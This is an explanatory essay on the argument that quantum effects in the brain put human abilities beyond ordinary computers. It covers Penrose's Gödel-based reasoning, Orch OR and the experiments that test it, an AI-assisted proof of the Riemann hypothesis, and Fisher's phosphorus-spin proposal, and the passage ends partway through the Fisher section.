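# Whether quantum effects make brain-like computation impossible to build, and which problems quantum computers make easy

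## The argument and the terms it depends on

Quantum mechanics is the physical theory of matter and light at the scale of atoms and below. It underlies all of chemistry, and so everything that happens in a living cell. Since the 1960s a number of physicists and philosophers have proposed something more specific: that the brain exploits quantum behaviour in a way that ordinary computers do not. Some of them conclude that no ordinary computer could ever do what a brain does. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

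1. The brain's abilities depend on quantum effects.
2. Silicon machines cannot reproduce those effects.
3. Therefore silicon machines cannot match the brain's abilities.

"Silicon machine" means an ordinary digital computer, whatever program it runs. The argument has a gap, because a machine might reach the same results in a different way. In *Between The Motion And The Act*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin (1995) imagined a mathematician whose brain could run through all the natural numbers, checking that each is the sum of four squares. No computer can finish infinitely many checks, but it can reach the same answer by other means, such as a proof. The conclusion therefore needs the further assumption that only these quantum effects, or a faithful simulation of them, can produce the abilities in question.

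The argument's best-known defender is the Oxford mathematical physicist Roger Penrose. In a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) argued that conscious thinking draws on an undiscovered physical law that no computer can simulate. He and the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff later proposed a theory, Orch OR, that places the process in microtubules, which are hollow protein cylinders inside cells. Matthew Fisher, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, relies only on known physics. *Quantum Cognition* (Fisher, 2015) explores whether the nuclei of phosphorus atoms could store and process quantum information in the brain. In the online discussion *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, the philosopher David Pearce expects experiments on very short timescales to find organised quantum states behind the unity of experience.

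On the other side, the physicist Max Tegmark calculated in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* (1999) that such states would vanish far too quickly to influence thought. In *Nontrivial quantum effects in biology* (2007), the quantum physicists Wiseman and Eisert added that a warm brain lacks the precision quantum computing demands, and that an animal would gain little from quantum computing. In *Can computers become conscious?*, his notes for a 2016 debate with Penrose, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson saw no compelling reason to think that any physical process solves uncomputable problems, though he took seriously the possibility that nobody can copy a brain.

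### Quantum states

Fisher's candidate, the phosphorus nucleus, makes a convenient example. It has a property called spin, and a measurement of the spin along a vertical axis gives one of two results, up or down. Before the measurement the nucleus can be in a *superposition*, a state that combines both alternatives:

a|↑⟩ + b|↓⟩

The *amplitudes* a and b are complex numbers. The squared size of each is the probability of the matching result, so |a|² + |b|² = 1. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.8, the measurement gives "up" 36% of the time and "down" 64% of the time. A *qubit* is a two-state system that serves as a unit of quantum information.

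An experiment can distinguish a superposition from ignorance about which way the spin points. If a = b = 1/√2, a vertical measurement gives up or down with equal chance, but a horizontal measurement gives "right" every time, because the amplitudes for "left" cancel. If the sign of b is changed, the horizontal measurement gives "left" every time, while the vertical odds stay even. If a coin toss instead determines whether the nucleus is set up or down, the vertical odds are still even, but so are the horizontal odds, because no amplitudes cancel. Quantum computers depend on arranging such cancellations so that the amplitudes for wrong answers shrink and those for right answers grow.

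*Entanglement* requires at least two parts. A pair of nuclei has four alternatives (up-up, up-down, down-up and down-down), each with its own amplitude. Fisher's scheme relies on pairs in the state

(|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2

If a measurement finds one of the two spins up, measuring the other along the same axis will find it down, however far apart the nuclei are. The pair has a complete state, but neither nucleus has one of its own. Each extra nucleus doubles the number of possible combinations of up and down spins, so n nuclei have 2ⁿ. The calcium phosphate cluster that Fisher proposes as a memory contains six phosphorus nuclei, which have 64 combinations.

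*Decoherence* is the loss of a superposition as the surroundings pick up information about the system. Suppose nearby water molecules move slightly differently depending on whether the nucleus is up or down. The nucleus is then entangled with the water, and a horizontal measurement on the nucleus alone gives left and right equally often, just as it did after the coin toss. *Coherence* is the persistence of the superposition before this happens. Nuclear spins interact so weakly with their surroundings that they can sometimes stay coherent for minutes. Larger objects lose coherence much faster. In Tegmark's example, a tiny grain in water is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, and the first collision with a water molecule would destroy the superposition for all practical purposes.

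A process in the brain can make use of superpositions if it finishes well within the decoherence time. A slower process behaves *classically*, meaning that it can be described without superposition or entanglement.

### Quantum matter and quantum computing

Everybody accepts Premise 1 on one reading, because all matter obeys quantum mechanics, including silicon. Transistors exploit quantum effects, as a participant in *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* points out, and nobody calls a laptop a quantum computer for that reason. If "depends on quantum effects" means only this, the premise is true of both the brain and the machine that supposedly cannot match it, so it does not distinguish them.

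The argument needs the stronger claim that the brain uses coherence to compute. Paul Werbos, in *What do neural nets and quantum theory tell us about mind and reality?* (2003), distinguishes "quantum devices" from "quantum computing". A quantum device may depend on quantum physics to work and still fit an ordinary model of computation. Quantum computing has to exploit coherence or entanglement for some purpose of the system as a whole. Werbos thought the brain probably contains quantum devices but does not do quantum computing.

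Wiseman and Eisert half-jokingly call a quantum effect in biology non-trivial if it would convince a biologist to take an advanced course in quantum mechanics. Proton tunneling through energy barriers and weak attractions between molecules are real quantum effects, but they don't pass this test. More importantly, they point out that a computer with many quantum mechanical parts is no more powerful than a classical computer if coherence stays within each part. To be more powerful, the parts have to interact while a superposition that spans them lasts. Even a well-established quantum effect in one protein is therefore weak evidence that the brain computes with quantum states.

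### Computability and efficiency

A *Turing machine* is an idealised computer that the mathematician Alan Turing described in the 1930s. It has an unlimited tape marked with 0s and 1s, a finite number of internal states, and a fixed list of instructions. At each step it reads one symbol. Depending on that symbol and its current state, it keeps or changes the symbol, moves one place left or right, and enters a new state. It continues until it reaches an instruction to halt. A *universal* Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape begins with a coded description of that machine. General-purpose computers are, in effect, universal machines with limited memory, which is why the same laptop can run any program that fits in its memory.

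A problem is *computable* if some Turing machine solves every instance of it in a finite number of steps, however many. Some well-defined problems are not computable. Turing proved that no single procedure can decide, for every machine and every starting tape, whether the machine will ever halt. Penrose warns that this result is commonly misread as identifying a particular machine for which nobody can determine the answer. For any single case the answer is yes or no, so a trivial program that prints the right word exists, even if nobody knows which program it is.

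Computability doesn't depend on how long a computation takes, but in practice time often determines whether the computation is feasible. Computer scientists call a method *efficient* if its number of steps shows *polynomial* growth, meaning it grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length n, such as n². Under *exponential* growth, such as 2ⁿ, each extra symbol of input multiplies the work by a constant factor.

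| n | n² | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

A machine that runs a billion steps a second finishes 10,000 steps in ten microseconds. It needs about 13 days for 2⁵⁰ steps and about 40 trillion years for 2¹⁰⁰.

The 2ⁿ in the table is also the number of amplitudes in a general state of n qubits, so a classical computer that tracks every amplitude soon runs out of memory and time as n grows. A quantum computer doesn't need to list the amplitudes, and it can efficiently solve some problems that have no known efficient classical method. The yes-or-no problems it can solve efficiently form a class called BQP. *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (2026) distinguishes two claims about physics. The physical Church-Turing thesis holds that physical systems can compute only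 what Turing machines can compute. Its efficiency version holds that physical systems can efficiently compute only what Turing machines can efficiently compute, and most researchers expect quantum mechanics to make that version false.

### Three meanings of "cannot reproduce"

Premise 2 could mean that the quantum effects are not computable, that they are computable but not efficiently, or that nobody can copy the exact quantum state.

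Penrose holds that the brain's action includes something non-computable, which "cannot be properly simulated by any computer", regardless of speed or memory. A quantum computer would not help because, as Wiseman and Eisert stress, quantum and classical computers can compute exactly the same things. Penrose therefore has to appeal to undiscovered physics. He also considers efficiency less central to conscious thinking than computability. Tegmark loses this distinction in his introduction when he attributes to Penrose and others the view that a successful brain simulation needs a quantum computer, since such a need would be a matter of efficiency.

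*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) also places the mind beyond computation, but without Penrose's new physics. It argues that a model of the brain would require the initial quantum state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles, together with the environment with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. The paper holds that nobody can build such a model, and that processes that cannot be modelled mathematically are not computable. This stretches the meaning of "computable". A state too large to measure or write down is a serious practical obstacle, but its size is no reason to think that the brain solves anything like the halting problem.

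The view that the brain is a quantum computer needs only the claim about efficiency. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) explains that the computation needed to simulate a quantum system classically grows exponentially with the number of particles. If the brain's workings depended substantially on coherence, a classical simulation could be possible in principle but impractical on any hardware anyone could build. Fisher's entangled nuclei would be an example, if they exist and contribute enough to how the brain works. But the remedy would then be to build a quantum computer, so the conclusion would apply only to ordinary chips. The argument also assumes that no approximation requiring less computation would be good enough. The person who opened *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?* sketched a similar case, based on the exponential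 growth of computation in quantum chemistry, and expected that acceptable approximations would be found.

A separate difficulty is that no device can duplicate an unknown quantum state, a result called the *no-cloning theorem*. A device that copied phosphorus nuclei would have to turn one "up" nucleus into two and one "down" nucleus into two. Quantum evolution acts separately on each alternative in a superposition, so the device would turn a|↑⟩ + b|↓⟩ into a|↑↑⟩ + b|↓↓⟩. That is an entangled pair, whereas a true copy would be two independent nuclei, each in the state a|↑⟩ + b|↓⟩.

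Aaronson asks whether a person's identity might depend on details that nobody can copy. His longer essay, *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), works out what would have to be true of physics for perfect brain-copying to be impossible. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) uses the theorem to rule out an exact replica of a person, but it leaves open whether thought involves only coarse features of the brain, which someone could measure without much disturbance.

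The theorem gives little support to an argument about abilities. No two people share a quantum state, and each person's state changes from one second to the next, yet people can still speak and reason. Wiseman and Eisert accept that quantum uncertainty makes a human being unpredictable in principle, while a digital computer is predictable. But they deny that the computer would therefore lack anything people value in human intelligence.

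Those who think the brain computes classically reject premise 1, so they need not settle which meaning premise 2 has. Chandaria and colleagues describe the classical view as mainstream, and on that view standard numerical methods could in principle simulate the brain's dynamics.

### Ability and consciousness

The argument's conclusion is about *ability*, meaning what a system can do, such as prove a theorem, hold a conversation or steer a body through a crowd. *Consciousness* is a different property. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, follow the philosopher Thomas Nagel and define it as there being "something it is like" to be the system. They classify 14 objections to the idea that digital machines could be conscious, one of which is that consciousness depends on quantum properties. Someone could fully accept that objection and still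 expect an unconscious machine to do everything a person does.

The philosopher John Searle takes roughly this position without appealing to quantum effects. He grants that a computer could in principle simulate a brain's activity, but denies that the simulation would have the brain's experiences. Pearce's prediction that classical computers will remain "insentient zombies" is also about consciousness, although he thinks that unified experience helped animals succeed in evolution too. Chandaria and colleagues treat consciousness and intelligence as independent in principle, but find that the features that suggest consciousness, according to theories of it, overlap closely with those that general intelligence seems to require.

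Penrose holds that a properly intelligent system has to be conscious, and that the outward signs of consciousness are beyond computation. In a passage Maudlin quotes from the later book *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose predicts that sufficiently long questioning would reveal that a computer-controlled robot is not conscious. For him, then, a finding about consciousness is also a finding about ability, but someone who rejects that link could accept a proof that consciousness requires quantum coherence and still doubt premise 1.

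## The view that minds rely on physics no computer can reproduce

Penrose argues from mathematical logic that the brain does something non-computable. He takes a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931 to show that mathematicians can recognise truths that a computer following fixed rules could never establish. Since mathematicians' brains are physical, he reasons that some physical process in them must be non-computable. He looks for that process in the collapse of quantum states, and Orch OR describes how it could happen in microtubules.

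Replying to nine critics of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose (1996) said he had other reasons for his physical and biological ideas, so they might still be correct even if the logical argument failed. But only the logical argument gives a reason to think that brains can do something computers cannot.

### The argument from Gödel's theorem

A *formal system* is a list of starting assumptions, called axioms, and rules for deriving further statements from them. The rules are explicit enough for a machine to check every step. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Gödel showed that every consistent formal system capable of simple arithmetic leaves some true statement about whole numbers unproved.

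In *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas used this theorem to argue that minds are not machines. A machine has a limited number of built-in assumptions and types of operation. These correspond to the axioms and rules of a formal system, and the truths the machine can produce correspond to that system's theorems. Gödel's method then yields a statement that means, in effect, "This formula is unprovable in the system". If the system proved this statement, it would have proved something false. So a consistent system cannot prove it, which makes it true. A person can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, but the machine can never produce it.

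Penrose's version uses Turing machines. It concerns statements that a particular computation never halts, which he calls *P-sentences*.

1. Number all the computations that take one whole number as input, so that C_q(n) is computation number q running on input n.
2. Suppose that a procedure A contains every method mathematicians have for showing that computations never halt. Given q and n, A halts only when it has established that C_q(n) never halts. Suppose also that A is sound.
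3. Give A the same number twice. A(n,n) depends on a single number, so it must itself be somewhere on the list, say as computation number k. Then A(n,n) is the same computation as C_k(n).
4. Now let n equal k, so that A(k,k) is the same computation as C_k(k).
5. If this computation halted, A would have established that C_k(k) never halts, which would be false. Since A is sound, the computation never halts.
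6. A reader who has followed these steps knows that C_k(k) never halts. A cannot establish this, because it could do so only by halting.

So A did not contain every method. Penrose concludes that mathematicians do not establish truths with an algorithm they could know to be sound.

Lucas argued that adding the missing statement to the machine's axioms only produces a new machine with a new Gödel statement. Programming the machine to add each new Gödel statement automatically doesn't avoid this, because some finite rule has to specify the endless list of additions, and Gödel's method applies to the system that includes that rule. Turing had objected that a person might outdo one machine but never all machines at once. Lucas answered that he only needed to find a fault in whichever machine someone put forward as a model of the mind.

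According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, if Lucas's argument succeeds, it refutes both the theory that the mind is a computer and the view that a machine could in principle have all of a human's cognitive abilities. Lucas allowed that machines might outperform people in nearly every respect. He claimed only that each machine would be unable to do at least one thing that a mind can do.

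### Knowing that one's own reasoning is consistent

Most logicians and philosophers who have studied the argument think it fails, and the most common objection concerns soundness. Gödel's theorem shows that if a system is consistent, its Gödel statement is true. A machine can prove this as well as a person can. To conclude that the statement itself is true, the person has to know that the system is consistent. Gödel's second theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. If a mathematician's reasoning were such a system, the mathematician could not prove its consistency either. Lucas conceded that at best we can call the machine consistent provided that we are.

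Aaronson doubts that people have any special insight into whether axioms are consistent. He is very confident that the standard axioms for whole numbers are consistent, and he thinks the usual axioms of set theory probably are too. He has no idea whether set theory remains consistent with one of the strongest additional axioms about infinite sets. He reaches these opinions by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent a computer program from using the same fallible process. Turing made essentially this reply in 1950, when he argued that people make mistakes, so there is no reason to demand that an intelligent machine make none.

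Penrose accepts that mathematicians make mistakes, but replies that these can be corrected. He says the important question is what people can perceive in principle, by an ideal standard of proof that mathematicians recognise and work towards. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it.

The reply sets a higher standard than science needs. Scientists need mathematics to be reliable, and methods can be very reliable without anyone being able to guarantee that they never fail. The ability to correct errors also supports the opposing view. A very simple program can start with the answer that every computation runs forever, simulate all of them a little at a time, and change its answer for any computation that halts. Its final answer for every P-sentence will be right. This doesn't contradict the unsolvability of the halting problem,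 because the program can't determine which of its answers are final. A reasoner that can revise its answers is therefore not bound by the limit that Gödel's theorem sets on formal proof. Penrose would rightly object that such guesses are not proofs, but then his argument depends on a guarantee of correctness, and the dispute is about whether people have one.

Someone who thinks the mind is a computer can still argue that people follow an algorithm too complicated for them to know, or one that is not perfectly sound. Penrose grants that both are logically possible but calls them implausible. An unknowable algorithm for mathematical insight would have to settle questions far beyond standard set theory, and such questions made no difference to our ancestors' survival. He thinks natural selection instead favoured a general, non-computable capacity for understanding. Aaronson reports that Penrose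 relied on this evolutionary argument, rather than on Gödel's theorem, in his opening talk at their 2016 debate. Aaronson replied that claims that something could not have evolved have a poor record in biology. Penrose's argument also assumes that understanding is non-computable, which is what he set out to show. Natural selection could have favoured an algorithmic general ability to learn and reason, which people later applied to mathematics.

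Chalmers (1995) pointed out in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* that *Shadows of the Mind* contains a second argument from Gödel's theorem, which critics had largely ignored. A mathematician supposes that a formal system F captures all her methods of proof. She trusts her methods, so on that supposition F is sound, and so is F', the system made by adding the supposition to F. The Gödel statement of F' must then be true, although F' cannot prove it. But she reached that statement using only her own methods and the supposition, which is all that F' contains. She concludes that F does not capture all her methods.

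Chalmers objected that no reasoner can consistently know itself to be sound. Penrose replied that the contradiction arises only when a reasoner makes claims of every kind. He described an imaginary system that makes claims only about P-sentences, is always right, and believes in its own soundness without contradiction. Such a system could not be a computer, because it would have to solve the halting problem. A computer that held the same belief and drew conclusions about P-sentences from it would derive its own Gödel statement and so be inconsistent. For the second argument to show that people are not computers, their trust in their own reasoning must therefore be certain to be correct, which critics deny.

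Penrose and Aaronson argued about this in the discussion after their talks. Penrose said that Aaronson had misunderstood him, and that he was not claiming a mystical ability to see that systems are consistent. He argued that anyone who relies on a system S already implicitly accepts a stronger system, S plus the statement that S is consistent, and that people's ability to keep moving to stronger systems is not algorithmic. A single move of this kind is easy to program, but after infinitely many moves the reasoner needs a notation for the stages already passed, and no algorithm can pick out all the correct notations. Aaronson replied in a later comment that people can also choose the wrong notation.

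Penrose asked Aaronson whether he really found Turing's reply about errors satisfactory, and Aaronson said yes. They then discussed the mathematical community, which Penrose's book describes as converging on the truth even when individuals make mistakes. Aaronson was not sure that set theorists converge, except in the haphazard way that a community of robots might. Penrose said this too was a misunderstanding, and they ran out of time.

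### From mathematical insight to the collapse of quantum states

If the logical argument succeeded, a standard quantum computer would be no better a model of the mind than a laptop. The two can compute exactly the same things, so the quantum computer would also have its own Gödel statement. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) therefore hold in *Consciousness in the universe* that human understanding needs something "beyond mere quantum computation".

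They look for it in a long-standing puzzle, the *measurement problem*. Quantum mechanics has two rules for how states change. Between measurements, a state changes smoothly and predictably, according to the Schrödinger equation. When a measurement is made, a superposition changes at random into one of its alternatives, which physicists call *collapse* or reduction. But a measuring device is made of atoms that should also obey the Schrödinger equation, and the equation alone would put the device into a superposition too. Some physicists accept this and conclude that every outcome happens, each in its own branch of the universe. According to Aaronson, Penrose agrees that quantum mechanics in its present form implies these many worlds, but finds this so absurd that he thinks the theory must be incomplete.

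Penrose proposes that collapse is a real physical event, which happens whether or not anybody is looking. He calls it *objective reduction* and attributes it to gravity. In Einstein's theory, mass curves space and time, so an object in a superposition of two places would also put two slightly different curvatures into superposition. Penrose holds that such a combination is unstable and lasts on average for a time

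t ≈ ħ/E_G

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. E_G is the gravitational self-energy of the difference between the two arrangements of mass. When the arrangements differ only in position, E_G is the energy needed to pull two copies of the object apart against their mutual gravity, from complete overlap to their actual separation. More mass or a wider separation makes E_G larger and the superposition shorter. Hameroff and Penrose estimate that a lone electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a cat that was both alive and dead would collapse in far less than 10⁻⁴³ seconds. Physicists call this rule the Diósi-Penrose model because Lajos Diósi had proposed a similar one earlier.

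Penrose needed a process that matters at the scale of the brain and that existing theory does not fully describe, and he considered collapse the only serious candidate. But Gödel's theorem does not involve gravity, and an incomplete theory may have a computable completion. Until an experiment finds a deviation, Aaronson prefers to assume that quantum mechanics holds as it is, since its predictions have held up for some 90 years.

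### How Orch OR is supposed to work

In this theory, collapse happens everywhere, so Hameroff and Penrose have to explain what is special about brains. Normally an object in superposition soon becomes entangled with its surroundings. The surroundings usually contain most of the displaced mass, so they trigger the collapse and make its result random. Orch OR requires a superposition that carries organised information and stays isolated until it collapses by itself, which is what "orchestrated" refers to in the name.

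Hameroff and Penrose place these superpositions in the microtubules of neurons, mainly in the cell body and the branches that receive signals. Each tubulin protein has small electric or magnetic dipoles that can point in either of two directions, so it can serve as a qubit. Incoming signals set up the tubulins, which then enter a shared superposition and carry out a quantum computation. This computation might spread to neighbouring neurons through channels between the cells. When the superposition reaches the gravitational threshold, it collapses. According to the theory, the collapse is a moment of conscious experience, and the tubulin states it selects influence whether the neuron fires.

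The theory makes one claim about consciousness, that collapse produces experience, and another about ability, that collapse selects states in a way no computer could. Either claim could be true without the other. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, find the first claim incomplete because Orch OR doesn't explain, for example, why a particular collapse should feel like seeing red.

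The formula allows Hameroff and Penrose to estimate how much of the brain a conscious moment involves. They start from electrical rhythms of about 40 cycles a second, which often accompany consciousness, and so set t at 25 milliseconds. The required self-energy is then

E_G ≈ (1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ J s) / (0.025 s) ≈ 4.2 × 10⁻³³ J

Hameroff and Penrose suppose that a change in a tubulin's dipoles shifts its atomic nuclei by about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ metres, roughly the radius of a carbon nucleus. The self-energy of one carbon nucleus of mass m and radius r is about Gm²/r, where G is the gravitational constant. This is about 10⁻⁴⁷ joules, so the superposition needs about 4 × 10¹⁴ nuclei. They equate this to about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins, which would mean roughly 20,000 nuclei in each, a reasonable order of magnitude for a protein of that size. A neuron contains about 10⁹ tubulins. If one in a thousand of them took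 part, a conscious moment would involve 20,000 neurons.

The required self-energy is inversely proportional to the time. A 500-millisecond moment is 20 times longer than a 25-millisecond one, so it needs a twentieth as many tubulins, about 10⁹, or 1,000 neurons at the same rate of participation. The paper describes all these figures as extremely rough. Elsewhere, it gives E_G for the 25-millisecond case as about 10⁻²⁹ joules, over 2,000 times what its formula yields.

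Twenty-five milliseconds is a very long time for a superposition to survive in warm tissue, and Tegmark's calculation, discussed later, gives a vastly shorter limit. Newer versions of Orch OR use faster collapses. Ma and Wang describe one with a collapse time of 10⁻⁷ seconds, which needs about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one ten-thousandth of those in the brain. Collapses that fast would occur millions of times a second, so the theory explains the slower rhythms as *beats*, the slow pulsing produced when two nearly equal frequencies combine. In Hameroff and Penrose's example, oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz produce a beat of 40 cycles a second. Faster collapse makes decoherence less of a problem but requires far more of the brain to share a single quantum state. Ma and Wang consider it highly uncertain that neurons ever meet the condition for collapse.

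### Searches for radiation from collapse

In 2014 Hameroff and Penrose wrote that no experiment was yet sensitive enough to test gravitational collapse. They described a direct test that would put a crystal a hundredth of a millimetre across in a superposition of two places about one nuclear diameter apart, hold it there for seconds or minutes, and check whether it collapsed in the predicted time. Physicists have since tested one version of the idea indirectly, by looking for radiation.

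In Diósi's version, collapse is a continual random process that slightly jostles every particle. Charged particles emit radiation when jostled, so ordinary matter should give off very faint X-rays and gamma rays. Donadi and colleagues (2021) searched for this radiation in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*. They used a germanium crystal as both source and detector, shielded it with lead and copper, and ran it for about two months in the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, under about 1,400 metres of rock that blocks most cosmic rays. They found no sign of the predicted radiation above the background from ordinary radioactivity.

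The strength of the glow depends on a length called R₀, the distance over which the theory treats a nucleus's mass as spread out. A smaller R₀ means stronger gravitational effects and a stronger glow. The experiment showed that R₀ must be at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about half the width of an atom. Penrose had suggested that R₀ is the spread of the nucleus's own quantum state, which in the cold germanium crystal is about 0.05 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres. With that value the glow would have been over a thousand times stronger than the limit allows, so the experiment ruled out this version of the model. The XENON Collaboration (2025), in *Challenging Spontaneous Quantum Collapse with XENONnT*, used a dark matter detector at the same laboratory to tighten the best previous limit about fivefold.

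In *At the crossroad of the search for spontaneous radiation and the Orch OR consciousness theory*, Derakhshani, Diósi and colleagues (2022) worked out the consequences for Orch OR and concluded that it is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest version of the collapse model. A rough calculation shows why. The figure of 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins assumes each nucleus is a compact ball that moves by about its own radius. If its mass is spread over at least 0.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, some 20,000 times that radius, such a small shift hardly changes the distribution of mass, and the self-energy falls by the cube of that ratio, or about 10¹³. A 25-millisecond collapse would then need about 2 × 10²³ tubulins, but the whole brain has only about 10¹⁹ by Ma and Wang's figures.

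These experiments don't rule out Penrose's own proposal. It gives an average lifetime for superpositions but no equation for what happens to particles during collapse, so it doesn't predict any radiation. Only direct tests with massive superpositions could confirm or refute it. Versions of Diósi's model with a large enough R₀ also remain possible, but they make collapse much too weak to match the original Orch OR figures.

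### Whether collapse is non-computable

Even a successful collapse experiment would leave Penrose's central claim unproven, because no proposed law of collapse is known to be non-computable. The formula t ≈ ħ/E_G gives only an average collapse time, which takes simple arithmetic to calculate once the masses and positions are known. In the present form of the theory, Hameroff and Penrose describe the exact moment of each collapse as random, much like the decay of a radioactive atom. Diósi's equations also contain only ordinary randomness, which a computer with a source of random numbers can simulate. Randomness wouldn't support Penrose's claim, since a mathematician who guessed at random would have no special insight into P-sentences.

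Penrose's argument requires collapse to follow a definite rule that no computer could carry out, but nobody has stated such a rule. Hameroff and Penrose say only that collapse "could" select states according to some non-computational new physics. Writing in support of Orch OR, Sergi, Messina and colleagues (2025), in *The quantum-classical complexity of consciousness and orchestrated objective reduction*, attribute the exact time of collapse to a "yet-to-be-formulated principle" that is deterministic and non-computable. In Hameroff and Penrose's account, the timing is random. Penrose acknowledged in 1996 that his non-computable theory was still undiscovered.

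If somebody did propose such a theory, physicists could test it, but only indirectly. Penrose compares the problem to testing determinism. No experiment can show directly that planets move deterministically, but Newton's theory is deterministic, and physicists can test its other predictions. In the same way, they might accept a theory of collapse because its predictions succeed, and then prove mathematically that it is non-computable.

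Maudlin objected that human behaviour could never provide evidence for this view, because everything a person says or does in a lifetime is finite, and some computer program could produce it all. Penrose replied that the same reasoning would prevent scientists from inferring any physical law, since their observations are always finite too. He added that a program with stored answers to every possible question would be exponentially larger than the person it imitated, and that whoever filled it with correct mathematical answers would need to understand mathematics. This is a good reply to the proposal of a giant table of stored answers, but it is much weaker against a program that works out its answers.

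A non-computable process in microtubules would help a mathematician only if its results carried information about which P-sentences are true, and Orch OR includes no mechanism for this. Aaronson similarly doubts that non-computability is relevant to consciousness, because a device that solved the halting problem would seem to him just as robotic as an ordinary computer.

### What AI proofs show

Penrose's 1996 reply contains expectations that can now be tested against modern AI. *Shadows of the Mind* includes a dialogue with an imaginary robot that discusses mathematics fluently. Penrose used the robot in a proof by contradiction, meant to refute the premise that the methods of AI could ever produce an intelligent machine that does mathematics. In the reply, he wrote that he did not believe a computer-controlled robot could really talk that way.

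On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported that he found the proof with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

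The example is especially relevant because the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence. A program can search for a counterexample and halt if it finds one, and the hypothesis is true exactly if that program never halts. This is the kind of truth that Penrose credits to non-computable insight. Alpöge guided the approach, so some of the insight was human, but *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi Mowshowitz, November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

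The proof doesn't contradict Gödel's theorem. Lean's rules form a formal system, and if that system is consistent, there are P-sentences it cannot prove, but the Riemann hypothesis turned out not to be one of them. The proof also doesn't contradict Lucas, who expected machines to surpass people at most things. It is strong evidence against the broader claim that a computer cannot contribute original ideas to deep mathematics. Claude learned from human mathematics, so a defender of Penrose might say that people supplied the understanding, as with the table of stored answers, but nobody had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to store.

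Penrose could still say that Claude proves theorems without consciously understanding them. He would then have to give up the idea that mathematical ability reveals conscious understanding, at least for work of this kind. Lean verifies that each step of the proof follows from earlier ones, and its result would be the same whether or not finding those steps involved any conscious experience.

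## The view that the brain is a quantum computer

The view that the brain is a quantum computer needs no new physics, unlike Penrose's theory. It implies at most that classical computers could not match the brain efficiently. It requires quantum states in some part of the brain to last long enough to affect nerve signals, which take milliseconds or more.

Fisher has the most detailed proposal of this kind. Using a method he calls "reverse engineering", he listed what a quantum computer in the brain would need and searched biochemistry for substances that could do each job. His working definition of "quantum cognition" is entangled nuclear spins influencing how neurons signal to each other, so the proposal is about what the brain can do rather than about consciousness.

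### From phosphorus nuclei to firing neurons

Electric fields inside cells fluctuate constantly and disturb any nucleus whose spin is larger than ½, the smallest value above zero. A spin-½ nucleus responds only to magnetic fields, which disturb it much less. Among the body's common elements, only hydrogen and phosphorus have spin-½ nuclei, and Fisher chose phosphorus as the qubit. Phosphorus usually sits inside a phosphate ion, surrounded by four oxygen atoms. Fisher estimates the nucleus's spin stays coherent there for about a second. The ion needs only about a hundredth of a second to drift the width of a cell.

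The next requirement is entanglement. Cells store energy in ATP, a molecule with a chain of three phosphate groups. Breaking ATP down can release pyrophosphate, two phosphates joined together, and an enzyme then splits the pair. Fisher argues that the enzyme mostly splits pairs whose spins are in the entangled state (|↑↓⟩ − |↓↑⟩)/√2, called the *singlet*.

His reasoning starts from the quantum mechanical rule that when two identical nuclei of this type swap places, their joint state must change sign. The singlet changes sign when the spins swap, so the part of the state that describes the molecule's rotation must stay the same after half a turn. For the three other spin states, called *triplets*, the rotational part must change sign. Inside the enzyme, the molecule has to make a quarter turn, clockwise or anticlockwise, before it can break. The two end positions are half a turn apart, so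 the amplitudes for the two routes add up for a singlet and cancel for a triplet, which means triplets cannot break. If one route is slightly easier than the other, the cancellation is incomplete and a few triplets do break.

Fisher proposes that the separated phosphates combine with calcium to form *Posner molecules*, which serve as storage. Each is about a nanometre across and contains nine calcium ions and six phosphates. Nearly all calcium and oxygen nuclei have no spin, so they do not disturb the phosphorus nuclei. If the two phosphates of an entangled pair end up in different Posner molecules, those molecules are entangled too.

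The readout depends on the molecule's shape. Fisher assumes that a Posner molecule looks the same after a third of a turn. Its six nuclear spins then have a collective property called *pseudospin*, which describes how their joint state changes under such a turn and can be −1, 0 or 1. Two Posner molecules can bind only if their pseudospins add up to zero, so binding acts as a measurement. If molecule A is entangled with A′, and B with B′, then whether A binds to B is correlated with whether A′ binds to B′, even if the second pair is in another neuron. Yunger Halpern and Crosson's *Quantum information in the Posner model of quantum cognition* gives an example in which entanglement raises a binding probability from 33.6% to 100%.

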